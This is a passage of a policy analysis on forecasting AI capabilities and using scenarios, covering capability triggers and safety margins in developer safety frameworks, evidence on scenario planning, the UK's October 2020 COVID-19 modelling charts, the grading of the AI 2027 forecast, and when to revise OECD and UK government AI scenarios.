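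Officials might cut the lead time from twelve months to four by drafting the rules and signing the contracts beforehand. Planners could then set the trigger at 104 hours on the slower trend or 62 hours on the faster one, which would lead to fewer false alarms. But METR's older task suite is unreliable above 16 hours, so they would need a newer test to determine whether a model had reached those levels.

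Outside planners also have to allow for a delay in learning about dangers from models that a company uses internally, because the public may not see these models for three months or more. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) propose in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the American government regularly interview developers' employees and place auditors inside the companies, which could reduce this delay. They also recommend a unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, written plans with "red-lines" or "triggers", and regular drills.

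Drills would help show whether a trigger leads to action. If ministers still have to debate the evidence, find the money and decide which department is responsible, the decision could take much longer than the two months in the example. The plan should name the person who declares that the trigger has been reached and the measures that person can start without further approval.

The signpost should also be closely connected to the danger. A model could pass 44 hours on software tasks and still be of little use to a biological attacker, so a health department would do better to watch trials of laboratory skills. Planners can use more than one signpost, but if they wait for all of them, they will not act until the last one appears.

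### Forecasting when a model will cross a threshold

AI developers use triggers in their safety frameworks, which are company policies for dealing with severe risks from their models. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, defining capability levels and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

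Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the stricter safeguards were in place. Deciding what counts as "far enough" requires a forecast of how much the model might improve before the next test, since better tools and further training can make it more capable.

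If a developer tests every six months and the relevant capability doubles every 196 days, it needs a safety margin of about a factor of 1.9, which means it should act when a model reaches a little over half the threshold. With a doubling time of 89 days, the margin rises to 4.2. Monthly testing would reduce these margins to 1.1 and 1.3, so frequent testing can partly replace an accurate forecast.

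METR's (2025) template for developers following the EU Code of Practice includes both safety margins and forecasts. It divides each risk into capability tiers, describes the protections required at each tier, and estimates when the developer may reach the higher tiers. It also sets trigger points for quick tests and full evaluations during development and use.

A developer needs the forecast to know when to start building safeguards, long before it makes a final decision about a model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises the EU Code as requiring a developer to decide whether to develop, release or use a model according to whether its risks are acceptable. The developer needs test results and a risk assessment to make that decision.

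A median date is a poor deadline for preparing safeguards. Suppose a developer's median forecast is that it will cross a capability threshold in 18 months, with a 10% chance that it will do so within eight. If the safeguards take ten months to prepare, there is more than a 10% chance that they will be late even if work starts now. Waiting eight months, as the median date would allow, would increase that chance. If being late would have serious consequences, the developer should start now.

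A developer can also hold a model back until the safeguards are ready, which a government facing criminals with an openly available model cannot do. This makes a late forecast less dangerous, as long as the developer waits and does not use the model internally in the meantime. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. That left Anthropic to judge whether temporary measures were good enough.

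Developers have a reason to forecast a late date, because doing so postpones expensive work and makes their current plans look adequate. Even honest forecasters have usually underestimated progress on benchmarks. Outside reviewers should therefore compare developers' forecasts with measured trends and score them once the models arrive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers who follow the Code are presumed to comply with the AI Act, so regulators have good reason to check whether those developers' forecasts are more than a formality.

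The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular Risk Reports. A roadmap for safety work is most useful beside a threshold forecast, because readers can then see whether the safeguards are likely to arrive before the capability. In April, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its roadmap goals. One was to produce an internal report on how different data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. The other was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and Anthropic has replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. Completing a report or starting a project is easier to verify than reducing a risk, but it is weaker evidence of whether the company will be ready.

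### Whether scenario exercises improve decisions

There is little evidence that scenario exercises lead to better decisions. Frith and Tapinos (2020) found that most of the literature explains how to run them and asserts that they work, but rarely shows how any part of the process leads to a particular result. The British government says that departments have used its AI scenarios widely and often ask for them. This shows that officials find the scenarios useful, but not that the scenarios improved policy.

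Business success stories have a similar weakness. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that a scenario about a deregulated global market strongly influenced managers at the delivery company UPS, which bought a chain of more than 3,500 American shops in 2001. UPS might have bought the shops anyway, and companies are less likely to publicise scenarios that led to bad purchases.

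The best direct evidence comes from Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They found only three earlier experiments on managers' judgement, all using students. Scenarios made the students less confident in their estimates in one experiment and more confident in another. A separate study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may be more likely to have time for it.

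Phadnis and colleagues held three workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing real investments, such as roads, railways and ports, for the next 30 years. Experts gave their recommendations beforehand, spent time on one scenario and then saw how the investments fared in all of them. At a state transport department, the recommendation or the expert's confidence in it changed in 55% of the 343 judgements. At a port, about 70% of 285 judgements changed. Average confidence at the port barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814, and confidence at the transport department showed no clear overall change either.

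After working with a single scenario, experts tended to favour investments that did well in it and turn against those that did badly. Giving officials only one scenario, or a set in which AI always advances quickly, can therefore steer their recommendations. After seeing several scenarios, the experts preferred more flexible investments, which suits adaptive planning.

These results do not show that the new judgements were better. Nobody will know for decades which investments were worthwhile, and even then it will be hard to tell how much the workshop contributed. The workshop also had no control group, because the agencies wanted to use everyone's advice. Some experts might have changed their minds after any full day of discussion with colleagues, even without scenarios.

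Scenarios can also fail to reach decision-makers. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, describe an American transport company whose managers had lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but were reluctant to present their scenarios to top executives. One senior engineer worried that the scenarios would seem like fiction to people used to evidence and data. Schoemaker and Phadnis argue that scenario planning brings benefits only when companies connect it to their other processes. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of research on scenarios in policymaking, similarly recommends involving policymakers directly while the scenarios are being written.

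GO-Science could test its exercises at little cost by choosing at random which policy teams use the AI scenarios first and giving the others the same amount of time to review their plans by their usual methods. Reviewers who did not know which method each team had used could then count the serious weaknesses it had found and the changes it had made. This would separate the effect of the scenarios from the effect of spending a day thinking about the plan, though it could not show which policies will succeed in 2030.

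## Presenting and revising forecasts and scenarios

On 31 October 2020, Boris Johnson announced a second national lockdown for England. Before he spoke, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, presented charts of how the epidemic might develop. One showed four curves of daily deaths over the winter, the highest of which peaked above 4,000. The next showed SPI-M-O's projection of hospital admissions for the following six weeks. In the *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), Johnson said that "no responsible PM can ignore the message of those figures".

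A caption in capital letters stated that the four curves were scenarios, not predictions or forecasts. Vallance also told viewers that the six-week figures were more reliable. These warnings did not work very well. Three days later, at the hearing recorded in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020), the MP Graham Stringer told him that most people would take home the message of 4,000 deaths a day.

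### What the four curves were for

Four academic groups produced the curves between 9 and 19 October. SPI-M-O describes them as preparatory work for a new reasonable worst case. The groups assumed that R would start between 1.3 and 1.5, that transmission would rise by about 10% over the winter, and that there would be no new measures. Neil Ferguson, whose group at Imperial College London drew one of the curves, confirmed in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown* that they were meant to be pessimistic.

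By the time of the press conference, SPI-M-O had lowered its estimate of R to between 1.1 and 1.3, and local restrictions had been in force for over two weeks. The highest curve, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, was already wrong. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, read about 1,000 deaths for 1 November off that curve, when the true figure was just over 200. They read 486, 266 and 234 off the other three. The new restrictions cannot explain the gap, because most people who died by 1 November had caught the virus before those restrictions began.

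Vallance told the committee that it would be unfair to call the Cambridge model discredited, because its curve was only a reasonable worst-case scenario. That defence applies to the curve's December peak, which depended on assumptions about the winter, but not to its first two weeks, which anyone could have checked against the death count before the broadcast.

Jeremy Hunt, who chaired the parliamentary health committee, complained instead that the first chart showed deaths reaching two to four times their spring peak, while the next showed hospital admissions only about 25% above theirs. Vallance replied that the charts covered different periods, and apologised if they were confusing. The charts also showed different quantities, so viewers could not reconcile them.

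The government could have made its case without the 4,000 figure. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, told the committee that much of his advice came from simple counts. Viewers could have followed these without a model. English hospitals had 536 COVID-19 patients on 7 September, over 2,500 at the beginning of October and more than 10,000 on 3 November. From the beginning of October, the number doubled about every 16 or 17 days.

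### What the regulator said

The Office for Statistics Regulation criticised how the government had published the figures. Its *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (2020) notes that the sources for the slides appeared three days after the slides, and that the government had not openly shared the data and assumptions behind the reasonable worst case. The regulator asks governments to publish a model's results, methods and main assumptions when they refer to it in public. SPI-M-O's explanation of the four curves has the same date as the press conference, but its *Preparatory analysis long term scenarios* (2020) came out only on 27 November, three weeks into the lockdown.

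In *Transparency of data related to COVID-19*, Humpherson told Vallance on the regulator's behalf that delays in publishing data could confuse the public and undermine confidence in the statistics. Vallance (2020), in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, agreed that publishing promptly was important, but explained that his office did not own the data and could not always release it quickly. Advisers can avoid this problem if, before showing a chart, they get permission to publish its assumptions.

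The six-week projections contained an error too. According to Full Fact's *How media reporting of modelling has shaped our understanding of the pandemic* (2021), the government later cut the upper limit for daily admissions from 9,000 to 6,000, leaving the central estimate unchanged. City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reports that the upper limit for deaths fell from 1,500 a day to just under 1,000. A note on the *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) places the error in the interquartile range, the band that should contain the middle half of outcomes. Even a correct interquartile range leaves a one-in-four chance that the outcome will exceed its upper limit.

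Whitty saw a danger in publishing any worst case, because people misread worst cases as predictions. Mark Woolhouse, a member of the modelling group, told Full Fact that the media had jumped on the worst case every time he could recall. But the July worst case was kept private and leaked anyway, and in October a Telegraph headline claimed that deaths "could hit 85,000". The regulator's view that prompt publication makes leaks unnecessary therefore seems the better one.

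### What a correct chart would have shown

SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections and Scenarios* (2020), dated 28 October, already contained most of a better chart. An orange band shows admissions if current trends continue, and green and blue bands show admissions if strict measures cut R to 0.6 from 2 November or from 9 November. A dashed line marks the spring peak and a pale dotted one marks the official worst case. An official could compare acting now, acting a week later and not acting, in the same units and over the same six weeks. Further charts show earlier weeks' projections in grey, so readers can see how accurate they were.

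For the public, the chart would have needed a 90% interval, since few viewers know what an interquartile range is. The four winter curves should have been on a separate chart, with actual deaths up to 31 October drawn over them. SPI-M-O considered its long-term scenarios suitable only for qualitative information, so that chart could have shown a winter peak larger than the spring one without a precise scale. The Cambridge curve was already about five times too high, so it should have been removed or kept with a note saying so.

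### *AI 2027* as a story and as a forecast

*AI 2027* had a similar problem. The AI Futures Project called it one possible future and later noted that its own median dates were after 2027, but the title contained a year and the story was full of dated, measurable events. In January 2026 the project published a post about how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

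Readers had been checking the story against events since the first summer. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-fixing benchmark, in mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 82%, at the end of September, "remarkably close". *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* (2025), a comment on the forum LessWrong, took the same score as a sign that progress was well behind the story, because the prediction was published in April and looked only about four months ahead. If AI reached 85% in October or November, it would have taken 40% to 50% longer than predicted.

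The two readers disagreed because one measured the error in points and the other measured it in time. For a story about how fast AI develops, time is the better measure. The pace is

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time the story allows}}{\text{time it really takes}}$$

so the commenter's estimate is a pace of about 70%. In the results that Epoch AI compiled for the end of 2025, the best score was still only 80.9%, which puts the pace on this benchmark below a half.

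*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) takes a similar approach to the whole first year, and estimates that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, an event that comes 12 months into the story would take about 18 months. The project's later estimates were nearer 75%, which would cut this to 16 months. An average over the whole period also understates recent changes in pace. If the average rises from 65% after nine months to 75% after fifteen, the pace in the last six months must have been 90%.

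A pace below 100% can match the authors' forecast, because they expected events to move more slowly than in the story. Suppose an author writes a story in which AI takes over programming after 24 months, but has a median forecast of 36 months. A pace of 67% then matches the author's median. Readers can make this comparison only if the author publishes the median, and an interval around it, beside the story.

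Grading a forecast can also reveal that its starting point was wrong. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its study of the question. By late 2025, the project thought AI had only just reached the speed-up it had originally assumed for early in the year. That meant there had been no progress from the original starting point, but some from the corrected one. An analyst who didn't correct the starting point would have slowed the whole projection to fix an error that was only in its first value.

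The grades so far apply mostly to the parts of the story that work as short-range forecasts, such as benchmark scores. They are little help in judging its ending, in which AI systems take over AI research and governments react, because a story's accuracy about 2025 can differ from its accuracy about 2027.

### Rules for wording and charts

Disclaimers failed in both cases, so a label such as "not a forecast" is not enough. Fiona Fox, who runs the Science Media Centre, told Full Fact that sub-editors pick the bigger number for the headline and people on social media then share only the headline. The condition therefore has to be in the same sentence as the number. The table gives an example for each kind of statement.

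| Kind of statement | Misleading | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The task horizon will reach 24 hours this year. | We give a 50% chance that METR will measure a 50% task horizon above 24 hours by 31 December. |
| Projection | Admissions will pass the spring peak in late November. | If policy and behaviour stay as they are, admissions will pass the spring peak in late November. |
| Scenario | By 2030, AI does month-long jobs. | In one of our four scenarios, progress continues at its current rate and AI does month-long jobs by 2030. |
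| Reasonable worst case | There could be up to 85,000 deaths. | Hospitals should prepare for 85,000 deaths, which could happen if autumn measures work but winter measures are weak. |

The phrase "up to" is a particularly bad choice for a reasonable worst case, since it suggests a maximum.

A forecast or scenario also has to specify the quantity it describes. In September 2020 Vallance showed a scenario in which the United Kingdom was heading for 50,000 cases a day, and he later told the committee that the actual numbers had been very close to it. Full Fact later wrote that the 50,000 cases a day that some modellers had projected in October did not materialise. Vallance was probably referring to all infections, while the critics were referring to positive tests, which miss many infections. A chart of the task horizon is similarly ambiguous unless it gives the success rate and the version of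 METR's task suite.

A chart should use a different line style for each kind of statement and show actual data up to the day of publication. The date of the assumptions matters as much as the date of the chart, because in a fast-growing epidemic assumptions can become obsolete in two weeks. When advisers show a scenario beside a projection, both should cover the same quantity and period. The simplest way to improve a long narrative like *AI 2027* would be to put the authors' median date and interval directly under the title.

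### When the epidemic outran its worst case

The four curves existed because the previous worst case had failed. SPI-M-O had modelled that scenario in July 2020, with infections doubling twice by mid-September and government action then keeping them level until the end of October. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement* (2020) reported that infections still matched the scenario on 16 September.

Four days later, McLean (2020), writing for the modelling group, compared the latest figures with the worst case and found every measure below it. The country had about 196 hospital admissions a day against 271 in the scenario, and 27 deaths against 49, although the counts did not cover the whole United Kingdom. But she expected the epidemic to exceed the worst case within days, because infections were still rising and the scenario required them to stop rising. She also warned that testing and tracing would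 not work well in a large second wave.

The government announced new measures on 22 September, but the epidemic kept growing. On 30 September, SPI-M-O expected it to exceed the worst-case scenario within two weeks. A week later, SPI-M-O reported that infections and hospital admissions in England had already done so. It estimated between 27,000 and 57,000 new infections a day, compared with 12,000 to 13,000 in the scenario. By 14 October its estimate was 43,000 to 74,000, and on 21 October it reported that deaths had also exceeded the scenario.

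The assumption that the government would halt the growth in infections had failed, but the virus had not become more dangerous than the modellers assumed. SPI-M-O estimated that infections were doubling every 10 to 15 days. At that rate, 12,500 daily infections in mid-September would reach between 46,000 and 87,000 four weeks later, so continued growth was enough to explain the whole excess.

The main consequence for hospitals was less time to prepare. In the worst-case scenario, infections quadrupled during November to about 50,000 a day. England reached roughly that level by mid-October, six weeks early. A hospital that had planned to open extra beds for December needed them around the end of October. SPI-M-O thought the excess might last only three or four weeks if infections fell quickly, so the winter total could still have stayed below 85,000 deaths. But planners could no longer count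 on that, and they had no updated worst case to use.

The July document, in leaked text published by The Spectator, had advised planners to be flexible and to remember the limits of relying on a single scenario. A second scenario, in which the September measures failed, would have been more useful than this advice.

The statistician Sheila Bird, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to SPI-M document* (2020), pointed out that the October estimates came out two to three weeks after SPI-M-O wrote them, while infections were doubling in less than two weeks. She proposed that publication delays should never exceed the doubling time. The evidence for Hobbs and colleagues' AI scenarios ended in October 2025, and the OECD published the paper in February 2026, about four months later. That delay is about a month longer than the task horizon's doubling time on the faster trend, 89 days, but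 shorter than the seven-month doubling time they used. During the delay, the task horizon would have grown by a factor of 2.5 on the faster trend and 1.5 on the slower one.

### The OECD's paths nine months later

Hobbs and colleagues started all four of their growth rules from GPT-5's 80% task horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. In May 2026, METR measured a horizon of 186 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is 2.9 times the value under the fastest rule.

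Part of the gap comes from METR's switch to a new task suite, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% task horizon by 55%. If estimates for the 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, all the OECD paths should start 55% higher, as they do in the table.

| Scenario | May 2026, from the OECD's rule | Adjusted for the new task suite |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 52 minutes | 81 minutes |
| Progress Slows | 62 minutes | 95 minutes |
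| Progress Continues | 63 minutes | 98 minutes |
| Progress Accelerates | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |

After the adjustment, METR's reading is still 1.9 times the value on the fastest path. The change of suite explains about 40% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and it would have had to nearly triple the old measurement to explain all of it. The adjusted path doesn't reach 186 minutes until late October 2026, more than five months after METR's reading.

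Nearly all of this apparently strong evidence that progress is faster than in any of the scenarios comes from one model. In late April, METR's longest 80% task horizon was 1.5 hours. That was within a few minutes of all three growing paths after the adjustment, so an analyst who checked then would have found the OECD's rules almost perfect. Two weeks later, one new measurement doubled the record. Records rise in jumps, so a smooth path will often be too high just before a jump and too low just after.

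Suppose the 90% interval for a single reading extends a factor of 2 in either direction. A reading 1.9 times the value on the fastest path could then still be consistent with that path. Averaging it with a reading from a second model, tested separately, would narrow the interval to a factor of 1.6. If the second reading were also 1.9 times the path's value, the path would be hard to defend. The second reading adds less evidence if both depend on the same few long tasks.

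The three growing paths start so close together that almost any early surprise will fall outside them, so a reading above the range in 2026 is weak evidence about 2030. Analysts could fix this by setting separate ranges for the starting value and the first doubling time.

Progress Stalls only needs a higher plateau. The OECD should move it up to the latest reading and keep the scenario.

### When to check and what to retire

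SPI-M-O checked its worst case every week while infections were doubling every 10 to 15 days, so they could grow by a factor of about 1.5 between checks. To keep growth between checks to a factor of *K*, an analyst should check every

$$t = d \log_2 K$$

days, where *d* is the doubling time. With *K* at 1.5, the task horizon needs a check every 52 days on METR's 89-day trend and every 115 days on its 196-day trend. The other rows in the table are judgements, because adoption and harm have no comparable doubling time.

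| What to check | How often | Reason to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, such as the task horizon | Every two to four months, and after any change in the test | Two comparable readings outside the scenario spread |
| Actions that a scenario assumes | On the date the scenario gives | The action did not happen or did not work |
| Incidents and losses | Monthly | A serious kind of harm that no scenario includes |
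| Adoption | Twice a year | A level of use that no scenario combines with current capability |
| The list of critical uncertainties | Yearly | Experts would now choose different ones |

The second row shows the main lesson of September 2020. If planners had checked in the third week of that month whether the assumed action had stopped the growth, they could have started on a new worst case about two weeks before SPI-M-O reported the breach. An AI scenario might similarly assume that developers will agree on common safety rules by mid-2027. If they have not agreed by then, planners should revise the scenario without waiting for harm to appear.

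Analysts should retire a scenario when its main cause can no longer operate, or when two comparable readings rule out its path and no reasonable change to the starting point would save it. If a scenario has only missed its date, they should move the date. They should keep an embarrassing or unpopular scenario if it is still plausible.

Capability needs more frequent checks than the rest of a scenario set, as GO-Science's revision shows. GO-Science built its first five scenarios in 2023, and the government updated them in June 2026. Over three years, the task horizon grows by a factor of nearly 50 if it doubles every 196 days, and about 5,000 if it doubles every 89. The other axes changed more slowly, and a full rewrite every three years may be enough for them. Separating job losses from AI use was a good reason for a full rewrite, since a country can have widespread AI use with few job losses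 or many. A short yearly note on capability would have filled the gap between the two editions with little effort.

The revision also makes scores hard to compare between the 2023 and 2026 sets. The lowest capability score in 2026 describes AI well beyond that year's systems, so a score of 1 probably represents more advanced AI than it did in 2023. Each new edition should show where the old scenarios would fall on the new scale.

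Old versions must stay available, with their dates, assumptions and definitions, or nobody can score them. Corrections should appear beside the original figures. The government did not do this when it replaced the slides from October 2020. Deciding in advance what would count as a failure also helps. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and lists the evidence that would reverse each grade. It rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

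The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Few forecasters are as open about their record, but a hit rate of 48% is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each event was thought to be. The rate would be excellent for events given a 30% chance and poor for events given an 80% chance. An archive of forecasts should therefore record the original probabilities as well as the results.

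Scenarios have no probabilities to score, but an archive can still show whether a revision improved the set. The 2023 British set included a scenario in which AI was highly capable but few people used it, and the 2026 set has no such scenario. If 2030 turns out that way, only the 2023 set will have covered it.
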